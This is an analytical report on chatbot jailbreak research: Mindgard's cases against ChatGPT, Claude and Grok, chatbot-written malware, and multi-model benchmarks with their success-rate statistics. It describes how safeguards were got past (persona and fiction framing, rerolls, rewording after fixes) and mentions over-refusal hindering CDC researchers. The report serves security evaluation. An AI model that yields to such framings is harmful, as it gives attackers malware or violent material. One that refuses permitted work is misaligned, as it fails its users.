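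The BBC identified the model as GPT-5.4 and called it the latest public version, while InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) called it the second most recent. Neither description identifies the model that drew the pictures. It was probably ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI introduced shortly before the test, on 21 April, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

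Malwarebytes reports that OpenAI's text classifiers check a request before the model generates an image, and that a reasoning model then checks the image before the user sees it. It is harder to explain why the second check failed, because a bloodied body looks much the same however the user worded the request. It may have failed because OpenAI allows extreme gore in scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. A checker that follows this rule cannot reject every picture of a corpse, and a misleading prompt could affect how it judges the context.

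### Blocking a prompt and removing a weakness

Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers got round the block easily. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". OpenAI must have announced these safeguards before the BBC's article came out, because the article mentions them, although InternetUA dates them after it.

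Mindgard told the BBC that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. Graphic Online, which also carried the BBC's report, printed a redacted image that, according to its caption, Mindgard had made after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt. On 14 July Mindgard was still waiting for what it considered a satisfactory fix.

A developer can block a known prompt by training a classifier to recognise it and close variations. This is worth doing, especially when people are already sharing the prompt, because most of those who paste it in will then get a refusal. But the image model can still draw the same pictures, and an attacker can get them by finding wording the classifier misses.

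To remove the weakness, OpenAI would have to make the outcome depend less on the user's exact words. It could check finished pictures more strictly, train the model to ignore claims that its restrictions have been lifted, or remove violent images from the training data. These measures would stop more attacks, but a stricter check would also reject some legitimate pictures for journalism, medicine or horror fiction, and removing violent images from the training data could make the model worse at drawing them.

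Mindgard inferred from its continued success that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier", but the evidence does not settle this. If the new safeguards stopped 990 out of 1,000 variations of the prompt, a skilled tester might still find one of the remaining ten, and the resulting picture would look just as bad as if OpenAI had blocked only the original wording. Someone would have to run a large set of new variations before and after the fix and compare the attack success rates to tell the difference. Mindgard and OpenAI gave no such figures in their public accounts. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also rolling out protections that encouraged the model not to generate images in response to the prompt, so the fix may have gone beyond a filter.

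Still, this was the second time in a few months that Mindgard had worked round an OpenAI fix, and both fixes evidently covered only part of the weakness. In February, Mindgard described a technique for making ChatGPT generate nude images and put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Malwarebytes, Mindgard altered the prompt and continued to get concerning output.

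OpenAI has since compared version 2.5 of its image model with Images 2.0 on violence and gore. A better average score would be evidence of progress, but it would not show that Mindgard's technique had stopped working. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models who was not involved in the research, called the contest between safeguards and ways round them "a game of cat and mouse".

### What reporters could check

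The BBC saw how Mindgard prompted ChatGPT and some of the resulting pictures. OpenAI's decision to add safeguards also supports the finding, since the company would have had little reason to add them if it thought the problem wasn't real. The BBC's report gives no success rate and no count of harmless pictures, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get such images. Garraghan's suggestion that more testing would have uncovered worse material is speculation.

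Mindgard found that the same prompt worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. Axios reviewed the prompt and a video demonstration, but Grok repeatedly refused when its reporters tried the prompt (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. A technique that works on 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, while one that works on half of attempts will do so only about once in a thousand. Axios did not say how many times it tried, so its result casts doubt on the technique's reliability but does not show that the video was false.

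For the Claude finding, Mindgard published screenshots, extracts from the conversation and a list of its emails to Anthropic. A journalist could compare these with the original log and messages. Even a complete log of the successful conversation would leave out any earlier attempts that failed, and Mindgard does not say how many there were. One success by a specialist over 25 turns is too little evidence for the firm's later claim that "every crank on earth with a phone" now has access to an explosives expert.

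### Getting an answer from the developer

Mindgard's first reports to all three American developers produced automated replies.

| Chatbot | Mindgard found the problem | Mindgard told the developer | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7 February | 17 April | 5 May, by Mindgard |
| ChatGPT | early May | May | 18 June, by the BBC |
| Grok | 11 June | 12 June | 14 July, by Mindgard and Axios |

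Mindgard says it sent its report to the address in Anthropic's disclosure policy, and Anthropic's reply directed it to a form for appealing against an account ban. Mindgard explained the mistake the same day and asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team. On 22 April, Mindgard told Anthropic it intended to publish. In its follow-up post, Mindgard claims to have written five more times over two weeks, although its timeline lists only two further emails. It had received no other response by 6 May.

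A safety-reporting address fails its purpose when someone who reports a jailbreak gets an appeals form in reply. Mindgard's handling was not ideal either. It waited 69 days after finding the problem to tell Anthropic, which left users exposed while the company could not work on a fix. It then gave Anthropic 18 days before publishing, well short of CERT/CC's 45 days.

Press enquiries had more effect on OpenAI, which took further action after hearing from the BBC, though if Mindgard is right, the company had already tried to block the prompt by then. Moonshot, too, contacted Mindgard only after a BBC enquiry, by Mindgard's account. A journalist's call reaches a company's press office, which has an obvious reason to find someone who can answer. SpaceXAI, however, did not respond to Axios. Relying on the press is also a poor way to decide which flaws get attention, because reporters prefer bombs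 and bloodied bodies to weaknesses that are serious but dull.

### Mindgard's commercial interest

Mindgard sells AI security testing. Its article on Claude ends by advising businesses to test their AI products continuously, and its article on Grok and ChatGPT invites companies about to launch a product to get in touch. Because alarming results are good advertising for this service, the firm has an incentive to publish its most dramatic successes, leave out failed attempts and describe its results in strong language.

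Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason to ask for attempt counts and outside checks, but it isn't evidence that the firm invented its findings. A firm caught faking a jailbreak would risk its reputation with customers. Testing also takes time and skill that someone has to pay for. The developers have commercial interests too, since customers are more likely to buy a chatbot they believe is safe. Their claims to have fixed a jailbreak therefore deserve as much scrutiny as a security firm's findings.

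## Malware written by consumer chatbots

Malicious code from a chatbot is easier to check than bomb-making instructions, which a tester cannot safely try out. The tester can run the code on an isolated computer filled with invented data and see what it does, and anyone else who has the code can repeat the test. Cato Networks, a network security company, ran such a test in 2025 on a password-stealing program. In 2026 the Dutch hacker Kevin Zwaan said he had got first Claude and then ChatGPT to write large amounts of malware, but there is much less evidence that his code worked.

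### Cato's password stealer

On 18 March 2025 Cato Networks announced that one of its researchers, Vitaly Simonovich, had used public chatbots to write an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other private data from a victim's computer. He had never written malware before, according to Cato's *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025). HotHardware's *Researcher Alarmingly Tricks DeepSeek And Other AIs Into Building Malware* reported that he had no coding experience at all, which Cato had not claimed. Simonovich worked as a mechanic and electrical technician in the Israeli Air Force before teaching himself security, according to VentureBeat's *Black Hat 2025* (2025). He now studies attackers' methods for a living, so he knew what malware does before he tried to write it.

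Simonovich used ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*. His jailbreak had the chatbot play a character in a fictional world where writing malware was acceptable. All four models wrote an infostealer. For the test, he saved fake login details in Google Chrome's password manager, and the program extracted them. Cato published parts of his prompts but withheld the complete code, so outsiders could not rerun the program.

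The reports differ on how much Simonovich had to help the chatbot. VentureBeat reported that the work took six hours, including sessions in which ChatGPT corrected its own faulty code, and Tech Monitor described several rounds of feedback. But Simonovich said he never asked the chatbot to change anything, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Chatbots Can Be Easy Prey for 'Zero-Knowledge' Hackers*. Both accounts could be true if he ran each draft, reported what went wrong and left the chatbot to find the correction. Even then, a person had to build the test, recognise a failure and keep going for hours.

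Cato tested models from early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Newer models write better code and many have stricter safeguards, so the test is a poor guide to how easily the same approach would work now.

### How the companies replied to Cato

| Company | Product involved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Acknowledged the report, later changed Copilot and credited Simonovich |
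| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | Acknowledged the report, later told a journalist that ChatGPT had behaved normally |
| Google | Chrome, the program's target | Declined to look at the code |

Microsoft's fix became public only in August, when Simonovich spoke to VentureBeat. The article does not describe the fix, which may have covered fictional framing in general or only Simonovich's story. Simonovich complained that the companies' responses were inconsistent and lacked urgency. The press reports do not date Cato's warnings, so it is unclear how long the companies had to act before Cato published.

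### Malware or ordinary programming?

In a statement printed in Forbes' *New AI Attack Compromises Google Chrome's Password Manager* (2025), OpenAI said that the code did not appear "inherently malicious", that Simonovich had not bypassed any safeguard, and that ChatGPT writes code but does not run it. On this view, there was no jailbreak to fix, because OpenAI had never meant to block code like this.

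OpenAI has a point, because a program that helps people move their saved passwords to a new computer does much the same thing as one that steals them, and no one can tell from the code whether the passwords' owner agreed. Cato's announcement and the press reports describe a program that reads passwords, but do not mention it sending them to anyone or getting onto a victim's machine.

In a case study, OpenAI reported that its model refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious content. The developer then asked for components instead, including code to read passwords stored in a browser. OpenAI described other components, such as a clipboard monitor, as not inherently malicious. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts requests to modify code in a "gray zone", where only context distinguishes innocent use from abuse.

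Refusing all such requests would also make chatbots less useful. Kurt Seifried of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, told TechNewsWorld that a chatbot would be safe but useless if it refused to say which chemicals are dangerous to mix in a bathroom.

Etay Maor, Cato's chief security strategist, disagreed in the company's announcement, saying that the chatbots' guardrails should have blocked the technique and did not. The conversation supports his view more than the code does. Someone who asks for a password reader without explanation could have an innocent reason, but Simonovich had cast the chatbot as a malware developer, so ChatGPT had the context that OpenAI considers decisive. OpenAI judged the code in its statement but did not discuss the story around it. Microsoft changed Copilot, which also suggests that it thought its product should have refused. A similar dispute arose in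 2026 over whether Claude Fable 5's help in finding software flaws was misuse or routine security work.

### Zwaan's work on Claude and ChatGPT

Techzine's *Anthropic Claude hacked*, published in January 2026, reported that Zwaan, who works for the security consultancy Q-Cyber, had got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce malware. The multi-turn attack lasted about eight hours and ran to 19,000 words. He mixed friendliness with emotional pressure and presented the safeguards as a form of oppression. In June, Techzine reported that he had used a related approach on ChatGPT running GPT-5.3 and 5.4 mini. The first attempt took about an hour and a half, and later ones took a few minutes.

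Sander Almekinders of Techzine saw passages of the Claude conversation and read all of the ChatGPT one. Zwaan also showed several examples of malware that he said ChatGPT had written. This is reasonable evidence that both chatbots stopped refusing, and Mindgard's jailbreak of the same version of Claude in February makes Zwaan's account more believable. But neither Techzine article describes anyone running the code, and a program that looks convincing can fail at once, as Simonovich's early drafts did.

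Zwaan's figures have even less support. He told Techzine that if he reused the text of the first conversation in 100 new sessions, Claude would comply in 80 of them, but the article describes no such test. Van der Hoeven reported in *Dutch ethical hacker jailbreaks Anthropic AI* that Zwaan gave a figure of 90% at a dinner for government security officials in The Hague, and that he had worked it out "in consultation with the model itself". A model's estimate of its own compliance can't replace a count of its answers to harmful requests. Zwaan also said at the dinner that he could manipulate every election on Earth from his living room, but neither jailbreak comes close to showing this.

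His explanation of why the method works is doubtful too. He says language models want to be free, but ChatGPT made its statements about freedom after a long series of leading questions. He said at the dinner that developers hard-code a model's guardrails, although refusals come largely from training. In June he said newer models were easier to jailbreak because they reason better, but in January he had found the newer Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.5. He also believes that no security product can detect his attack on ChatGPT, yet he lost access to the service soon after his first attempt. As with Mindgard's theory about respect, these are doubts about the explanation, not about whether the jailbreak works.

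It is only partly clear what the developers knew. In January, Zwaan expected Anthropic to fix the problem fairly soon, having recently reported it. He later said at the dinner that the company had "completely ignored" him. Yuri Bobbert, a professor at Antwerp Management School, said at the same event that people at Anthropic had told him about a hack from the Netherlands some months earlier. If his recollection is right, the company may have known about Zwaan's work without replying to him. Van der Hoeven adds that Anthropic has since strengthened its security, but he does not show that Zwaan's report was the reason and quotes no response from the company. The June article on ChatGPT does not mention a report to OpenAI or a reply from it.

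### From working code to public danger

A chatbot that writes malware may or may not put the public in more danger, depending on whether the code runs, whether it gets past current defences, whether attackers could already obtain something equivalent, and how much a novice gains. Cato showed that its infostealer ran, at least on a computer that Simonovich controlled. Zwaan's public evidence does not show whether the code in that case runs.

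Getting past a chatbot's safeguards also doesn't mean that the resulting malware will get past antivirus software. Neither Cato's announcement nor the reports on Zwaan's work describe a test against antivirus products. Some evidence comes from the security firm Outflank, where a researcher spent three months training an open-weight model to evade Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint. The malware it generated escaped detection completely about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025). The researcher put the rate for Anthropic's AI below 1% and for DeepSeek's below 0.5%.

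Those low rates are only partly reassuring, because an attacker with a copy of the defence can generate many programs, test them privately and use only one that evades it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8%, about a dozen attempts would give the same chance. The attacker would still need some skill to set up and interpret the tests. The figures date from mid-2025, before the ChatGPT models that Zwaan attacked, so current models may succeed considerably more often.

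One more password stealer could add only limited danger, since equivalent programs existed before Cato's test and criminals who could not jailbreak ChatGPT had other sources of help. According to VentureBeat, Google declined to examine the infostealer because it had seen similar samples. Forbes reported that infostealers had already compromised 2.1 billion login credentials. Simonovich also found an underground service that sold access to a chatbot without safeguards for $250 a month.

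A chatbot that can write many variations of a malicious program could help an attacker even if none of them does anything new. Antivirus companies collect samples of known malware and train their products to recognise them, but a freshly written program may match none of those samples. Google's answer made sense for the maker of Chrome, which wanted to know whether the program revealed a new way into the browser, but it has less bearing on whether a chatbot should write such programs on request.

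### How much a novice gains

Cato's central claim was that chatbots had created a "zero-knowledge threat actor", someone who could attack companies without expertise. The evidence came from one security professional, with no comparison group. His success suggests that inexperience in writing malware no longer stops someone who understands attacks. It is weak evidence that a teenager could do the same without knowing what to ask for, how to test the result or how to get it onto someone else's computer.

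A better test would give beginners the same harmless stand-in for a malware task, with half chosen at random to use a chatbot and the rest limited to a search engine. Assessors would run the programs without knowing who had written them. Repeating the test with experienced programmers would show which group gained more from the chatbot. Neither Cato nor Q-Cyber ran a test like this, so their findings cannot support a claim that novices gain the most.

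Reports of actual misuse often suggest that writing malware with a chatbot still takes skill. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a malware developer, banned by the company, who already knew the internal workings of Windows. In an older case, OpenAI found that its models had given the attackers no abilities they could not have got from public sources. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that most users of criminal forums were still asking for malware as if typing into a search engine. The most capable users stood out by combining knowledge of the field with a disciplined way of working with AI.

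These reports are also biased, since investigators write up the cases they catch and find interesting, and a beginner who fails may never appear in one. In August 2026, researchers at Cisco's Talos group who had studied chat logs that hackers exposed by accident found people of all skill levels using AI to develop attacks, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). This shows that novices use these tools, but not that they gain more from them than experts do.

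The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. A beginner who goes from nothing to a crude password stealer has gained a lot of ability, but antivirus software may catch the program. An expert who saves a month on a program that evades detection has learned little but can do far more damage. Anthropic has acknowledged that no agreed framework exists for rating a jailbreak's severity, so a security firm can stress how much the beginner gained while a chatbot developer points out that the code was nothing new.

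## Tests across many chatbots and how success is counted

One successful jailbreak shows that a chatbot can fail, but not how often it fails or whether a competitor's chatbot is safer. To find that out, a tester has to make many attempts under the same rules. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer. Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CNN have each compared at least ten AI products or models. All three published alarming figures, but they measured different things.

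### Unit 42's test of 17 web products

In late 2024, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 chatbots and other text-generating websites from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's list of the top 50 generative AI sites. The testers used each product's web page and default model, so they tested the same version an ordinary visitor would get, including any filters its maker had added.

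The testers had eight goals. Five were to elicit forbidden content: malware, weapons, hateful material, criminal advice and encouragement of self-harm. The other three were to make the chatbot leak its system prompt, training data or personal information. For each goal, the testers tried six techniques that need only one message and two that take several turns, with five prompts per technique and five runs of each prompt. That makes 25 attempts per technique on each product, and 3,400 per goal across all 17 products. The testers then read the replies and decided which attacks had worked.

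Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports that at least some attacks worked on every product tested. In attempts to get forbidden content, single-message techniques succeeded 20.7% to 28.3% of the time, depending on the subject, and multi-turn techniques succeeded 39.5% to 54.6% of the time.

The comparison favors multi-turn techniques, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that longer conversations work better. Unit 42 acknowledges that it picked the two multi-turn techniques because they were the most effective it had seen. The six single-message techniques included one that never produced forbidden content and the old DAN persona, which worked in less than 10% of attempts. Storytelling, which takes one message, succeeded in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts and was more effective than either multi-turn technique.

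An average over 17 products can also hide one very bad result. A technique for extracting training data succeeded in 2.4% of all attempts, or about 10 out of 425, but the successes all came from one product. The testers made 25 attempts on each product, so the technique worked on that one about 40% of the time. The product's users cannot find out which one it was, because Unit 42 anonymised all 17 to avoid giving a false impression of particular providers. Unit 42 does not mention reporting its findings to the companies.

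### Cisco's 88% and the biological-weapon test

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, the networking and security company, had got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The researchers gradually steered the conversations until the chatbots gave potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Constantin's (2026) report on the same test, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, also gave an attack success rate of 88% in its headline.

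The 88% almost certainly comes from a different Cisco test and is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) had reported a multi-turn success rate of 88.30% for one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. That rate combines every category of request in the test, from murder to extracting a system prompt. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models through their APIs and warned that the results do not describe finished products, which may have their own system prompts and filters.

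They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. Across all 15 models, they also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 multi-turn conversations. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
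| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

One setting cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%, so two testers could report very different figures for the same model and both be right. The ranking also depends on the type of attack. Nova 2 Lite did worse than GPT-5.4 on single prompts but better on multi-turn attacks. The single-prompt and multi-turn tests used different techniques, so the gap between their results is not due only to the length of the conversation.

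Conley and Chang caution against reading any of these figures as the rate of harm in ordinary use. Cisco chose the prompts partly because they had a high success rate. Conley and Chang also relied on existing labels of which attacks had succeeded, and did not recheck them or measure their reliability. Most results for one model in one category of request are based on five attacks, which is far too few to rank models within a category.

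Far fewer details of the July test are public. Digital Trends does not report the model versions, the number of attempts, who graded the answers in Cisco's test, or what Cisco told the three developers. Experts in biology and terrorism judged some of ChatGPT's answers dangerously accurate, but those answers came from conversations that ordinary users had started. This is evidence that real users have obtained accurate information, but the quality of the answers in Cisco's test is unknown.

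### CNN's eight out of ten and Mindgard's ten

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how chatbots responded to teenagers who seemed to be planning violence. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios covered school shootings, assassinations and bombings of places of worship. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a total of 720 responses.

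The researchers put warning signs about the user in the questions, such as racist remarks or language from misogynist "incel" forums. Eight of the ten chatbots still helped in more than half of their responses, ASIS International reported. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. Gizmodo found the results striking but said they seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour.

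In May 2026, Mindgard said it had "complete[d] the set" by getting plans for a school shooting from Claude and My AI. It tested only those two chatbots and added them to CNN's eight, although its method and standard of failure differed from CNN's.

CNN and CCDH measured how often a chatbot helped someone who made no serious effort to get past its safeguards, while Mindgard tested whether a specialist could get harmful output at all. Mindgard's tester continued a conversation in which Claude had already given instructions for explosives, and got the attack plan after "a few rerolls" (requests for a new version of the same reply). With My AI, the tester first used a persona jailbreak over several turns, then found that a pretext of testing worked in one or two messages, though the answers were less detailed.

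The results are compatible. Claude could refuse most requests from the apparent teenagers in CNN's test and still give a harmful answer to an experienced attacker who had spent a long time preparing the conversation. The chatbots may also have changed in the months between the two tests. CNN's figures don't show that Claude and My AI were safe in ordinary use, since neither refused every time. Mindgard counts one harmful answer as a failure, so both may have failed CNN's test by that standard.

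My AI's answers are also hard to count, because the chatbot wrote them as examples of bad answers. Mindgard argues that simulated rule-breaking is still rule-breaking. That is convincing when an example contains usable instructions, since a user can follow them however they are labelled. But some of the extracts Mindgard published encourage violence with little practical detail, so strict and lenient judges could score them differently.

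Snap, which owns Snapchat, answered Mindgard within a day. It said the behaviour "may not be ideal" but did not directly threaten its users or infrastructure, and noted that it warns users that My AI's safeguards may not always work. It then closed the report. Mindgard disagreed with the decision but praised Snap for answering promptly and clearly, in contrast to Anthropic. Mindgard published a week after first contacting Snap.

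### How repeated attempts add up

Every reroll gives the attacker another chance, so a success rate per attempt can make a chatbot look safer than it is against someone patient. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

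1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.9^25, or about 7%, so the attacker has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how this chance grows at other success rates.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% | over 99.9% |

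Anthropic claims that its new classifier blocks one technique in over 99% of cases. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed, unless the company closes the account first.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 2.19% on single prompts means that about 44 of Cisco's 2,006 prompts worked. If every prompt had a 2.19% chance of working, an attacker who tried any one of them 25 times would have about a 43% chance of at least one success. But perhaps the same 44 prompts always work and the rest never do, in which case repeating a prompt would not improve the attacker's chances. Both possibilities produce the same published rate, but a tester can tell them apart by running each prompt several times and reporting the results for each one.

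When some prompts work better than others, the formula overstates an attacker's chance of succeeding by repeating one of them. Suppose half the prompts succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do, for an average of 10%. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and runs it 25 times has about a 50% chance of success, not the 93% in the table.

The formula can also understate the risk when the attacker learns from each reply. But a refusal early in a conversation may make the model more likely to refuse again.

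Margins of error also depend on whether attempts are independent. Conley and Chang calculated theirs as if every multi-turn attack were a separate trial, but the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. Attacks in the same conversation share a history and probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is likely larger than the published margins.

### When every attempt fails

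A jailbreak may still be possible even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true success rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with n failures at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 attempts, this upper limit is close to 3/n.

After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

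Unit 42's multi-turn techniques never extracted training data in 850 attempts, which suggests an average rate below about 0.35% across the 17 products. But the testers made only 50 of those attempts on any one product, whose own rate could therefore be as high as 6%. With five attempts, the number behind many of Cisco's results for one model and one subject, even a complete run of failures is compatible with a true rate of 45%. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few attempts and would give 60%.)

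### What counts as a harmful answer

Researchers use different standards for what counts as a successful jailbreak when they calculate success rates. Some count any response that does not explicitly refuse. Others require a serious attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give this as one reason they could not always reproduce the success rates in other researchers' papers. Some of those papers also tested older models, or tuned an attack to a model on which it worked unusually well.

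A fluent answer that appears to meet the strictest standard may still be wrong or useless. A bread recipe with ten times too much salt reads as smoothly as a correct one, and only someone who knows baking would notice the error before tasting the loaf. Judging an answer about weapons likewise takes a specialist.

StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, grades how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. This should lower the scores of vague replies that only sound cooperative. It is less useful for catching detailed mistakes, because a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing.

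### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 on each of 11 subjects. They first sent every request in plain words, then sent it again, disguised or reframed using known single-message jailbreaks. They left out closed models partly because their terms of service may prohibit this kind of testing. They gave the developers 14 days' notice before publishing. They have kept the attack prompts private so that attackers cannot reuse them and developers cannot train models to pass the test.

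The plain requests provide a baseline, since some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the "resilience gap". The gap was 19.8 points in the previous benchmark, version 0.5, but the researchers have since changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, so the smaller gap does not show that models have become safer.

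In the benchmark, two models that other testers had jailbroken, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, even though FAR.AI had succeeded in at least 98% of its jailbreak attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark averages the results of 11 techniques, many of them weak, over subjects that include defamation and copyright, while FAR.AI's rate comes from three strong techniques on a narrower set of subjects. A model that resists most jailbreaks can still be very vulnerable to one, and attackers have reason to use the most effective technique. Among the benchmark's techniques, role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for techniques such as disguised text.

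Maple and colleagues do not know why some of the gaps were negative. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests, in which case a more capable model could be more vulnerable. A developer can also get a good score by training a model to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. The attack success rate does not penalise such refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Over-refusal can have serious consequences. For example, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

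The benchmark's top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe-answer rate of 0.1% or less. One unsafe answer to the 264 plain requests would exceed that limit, so a model can earn the grade on those requests only with a perfect record. But a perfect record is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without an unsafe answer.

### How often the automated judge was wrong

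Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so MLCommons used a group of language models to grade them. The models scored each answer on two scales, one for whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gave practical help. For most subjects, the highest score on either scale was enough for the answer to count as unsafe. An answer that approved of a crime could therefore count as unsafe even if it gave no help in committing one.

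To check the judge, the researchers collected human verdicts on 859 answers. Nine people independently graded 40 of them. They agreed closely on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on the two underlying questions of acceptability (0.54) and practical help (0.63). One person graded the other 819 answers, so the judge was checked mostly against that person's opinion.

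Compared with the human verdicts, the automated judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss fewer unsafe answers, accepting more false alarms as a result.

Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. If they did, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would have a measured rate of 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that the researchers reported under attack. The human-graded sample probably contained a larger share of answers that were hard to judge than the full test, in which many answers may have been plain refusals. The error rate in the full test is unknown, so nobody can correct the results by subtracting it. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, but accept that its errors may vary from one model to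 another.

### Language models as attackers and judges

In *ADVERSA* (March 2026), Owiredu-Ashley used language models both to attack chatbots and to judge their replies. The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Meta's Llama model to write attacks and used it to pursue five goals against each target, in conversations of up to ten rounds. The three target models also judged every reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and directly usable answer). A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave it 4 or more.

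Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, a rate of 26.7%. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. Claude failed twice and the other two models once each, but a difference of one conversation is too small to show reliably which model is safer.

All three judges agreed on the four jailbreaks. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or polite, which doesn't affect the success rate. Owiredu-Ashley also found several rounds in which a single judge would have differed from the panel's verdict, which is a good reason to use more than one. But no human graded the replies, and the judges could agree and still be wrong, since models trained in similar ways could all accept the same wrong answer. A model trained to avoid harmful text might also refuse to grade it or score it too low. Each model also judged its own replies, and there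 were too few of these replies to test for favouritism.

The attacking models were unreliable too. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a replacement. In trial conversations of up to 30 rounds, the replacement gradually drifted from its goal after about 15 rounds and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. In the main experiment it refused to attack three times, always against Gemini. Such failures make the target look more resistant than it is. Owiredu-Ashley counts the refusals as 3 of 10 possible turns against Gemini, but five conversations of up to ten rounds allow 50 turns, so the effect on Gemini's result was probably small.

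Three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round, and in the other conversations the targets' replies generally moved towards refusal. This seems to conflict with Cisco's finding that many models fail more often under multi-turn attack, but the attacking model had learned from single-message examples, so it may have been bad at long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley released the conversation logs and the judges' reasoning but withheld the attack prompts, so outsiders can check how the judges scored each reply but not how good the attacks were. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the developers because the techniques were already widely known.

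## CERT/CC and jailbreaks that affect several developers

Cisco and Unit 42 both found techniques that work on many companies' chatbots. Someone who discovers such a jailbreak may need to warn half a dozen developers, each with its own reporting form, and get them to agree on a publication date. For software vulnerabilities, the finder can hand this work to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC took on jailbreaks too in 2025, publishing a note in January about one that worked on ChatGPT and another in April about two that worked on several companies' chatbots.

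### The ChatGPT note of January 2025

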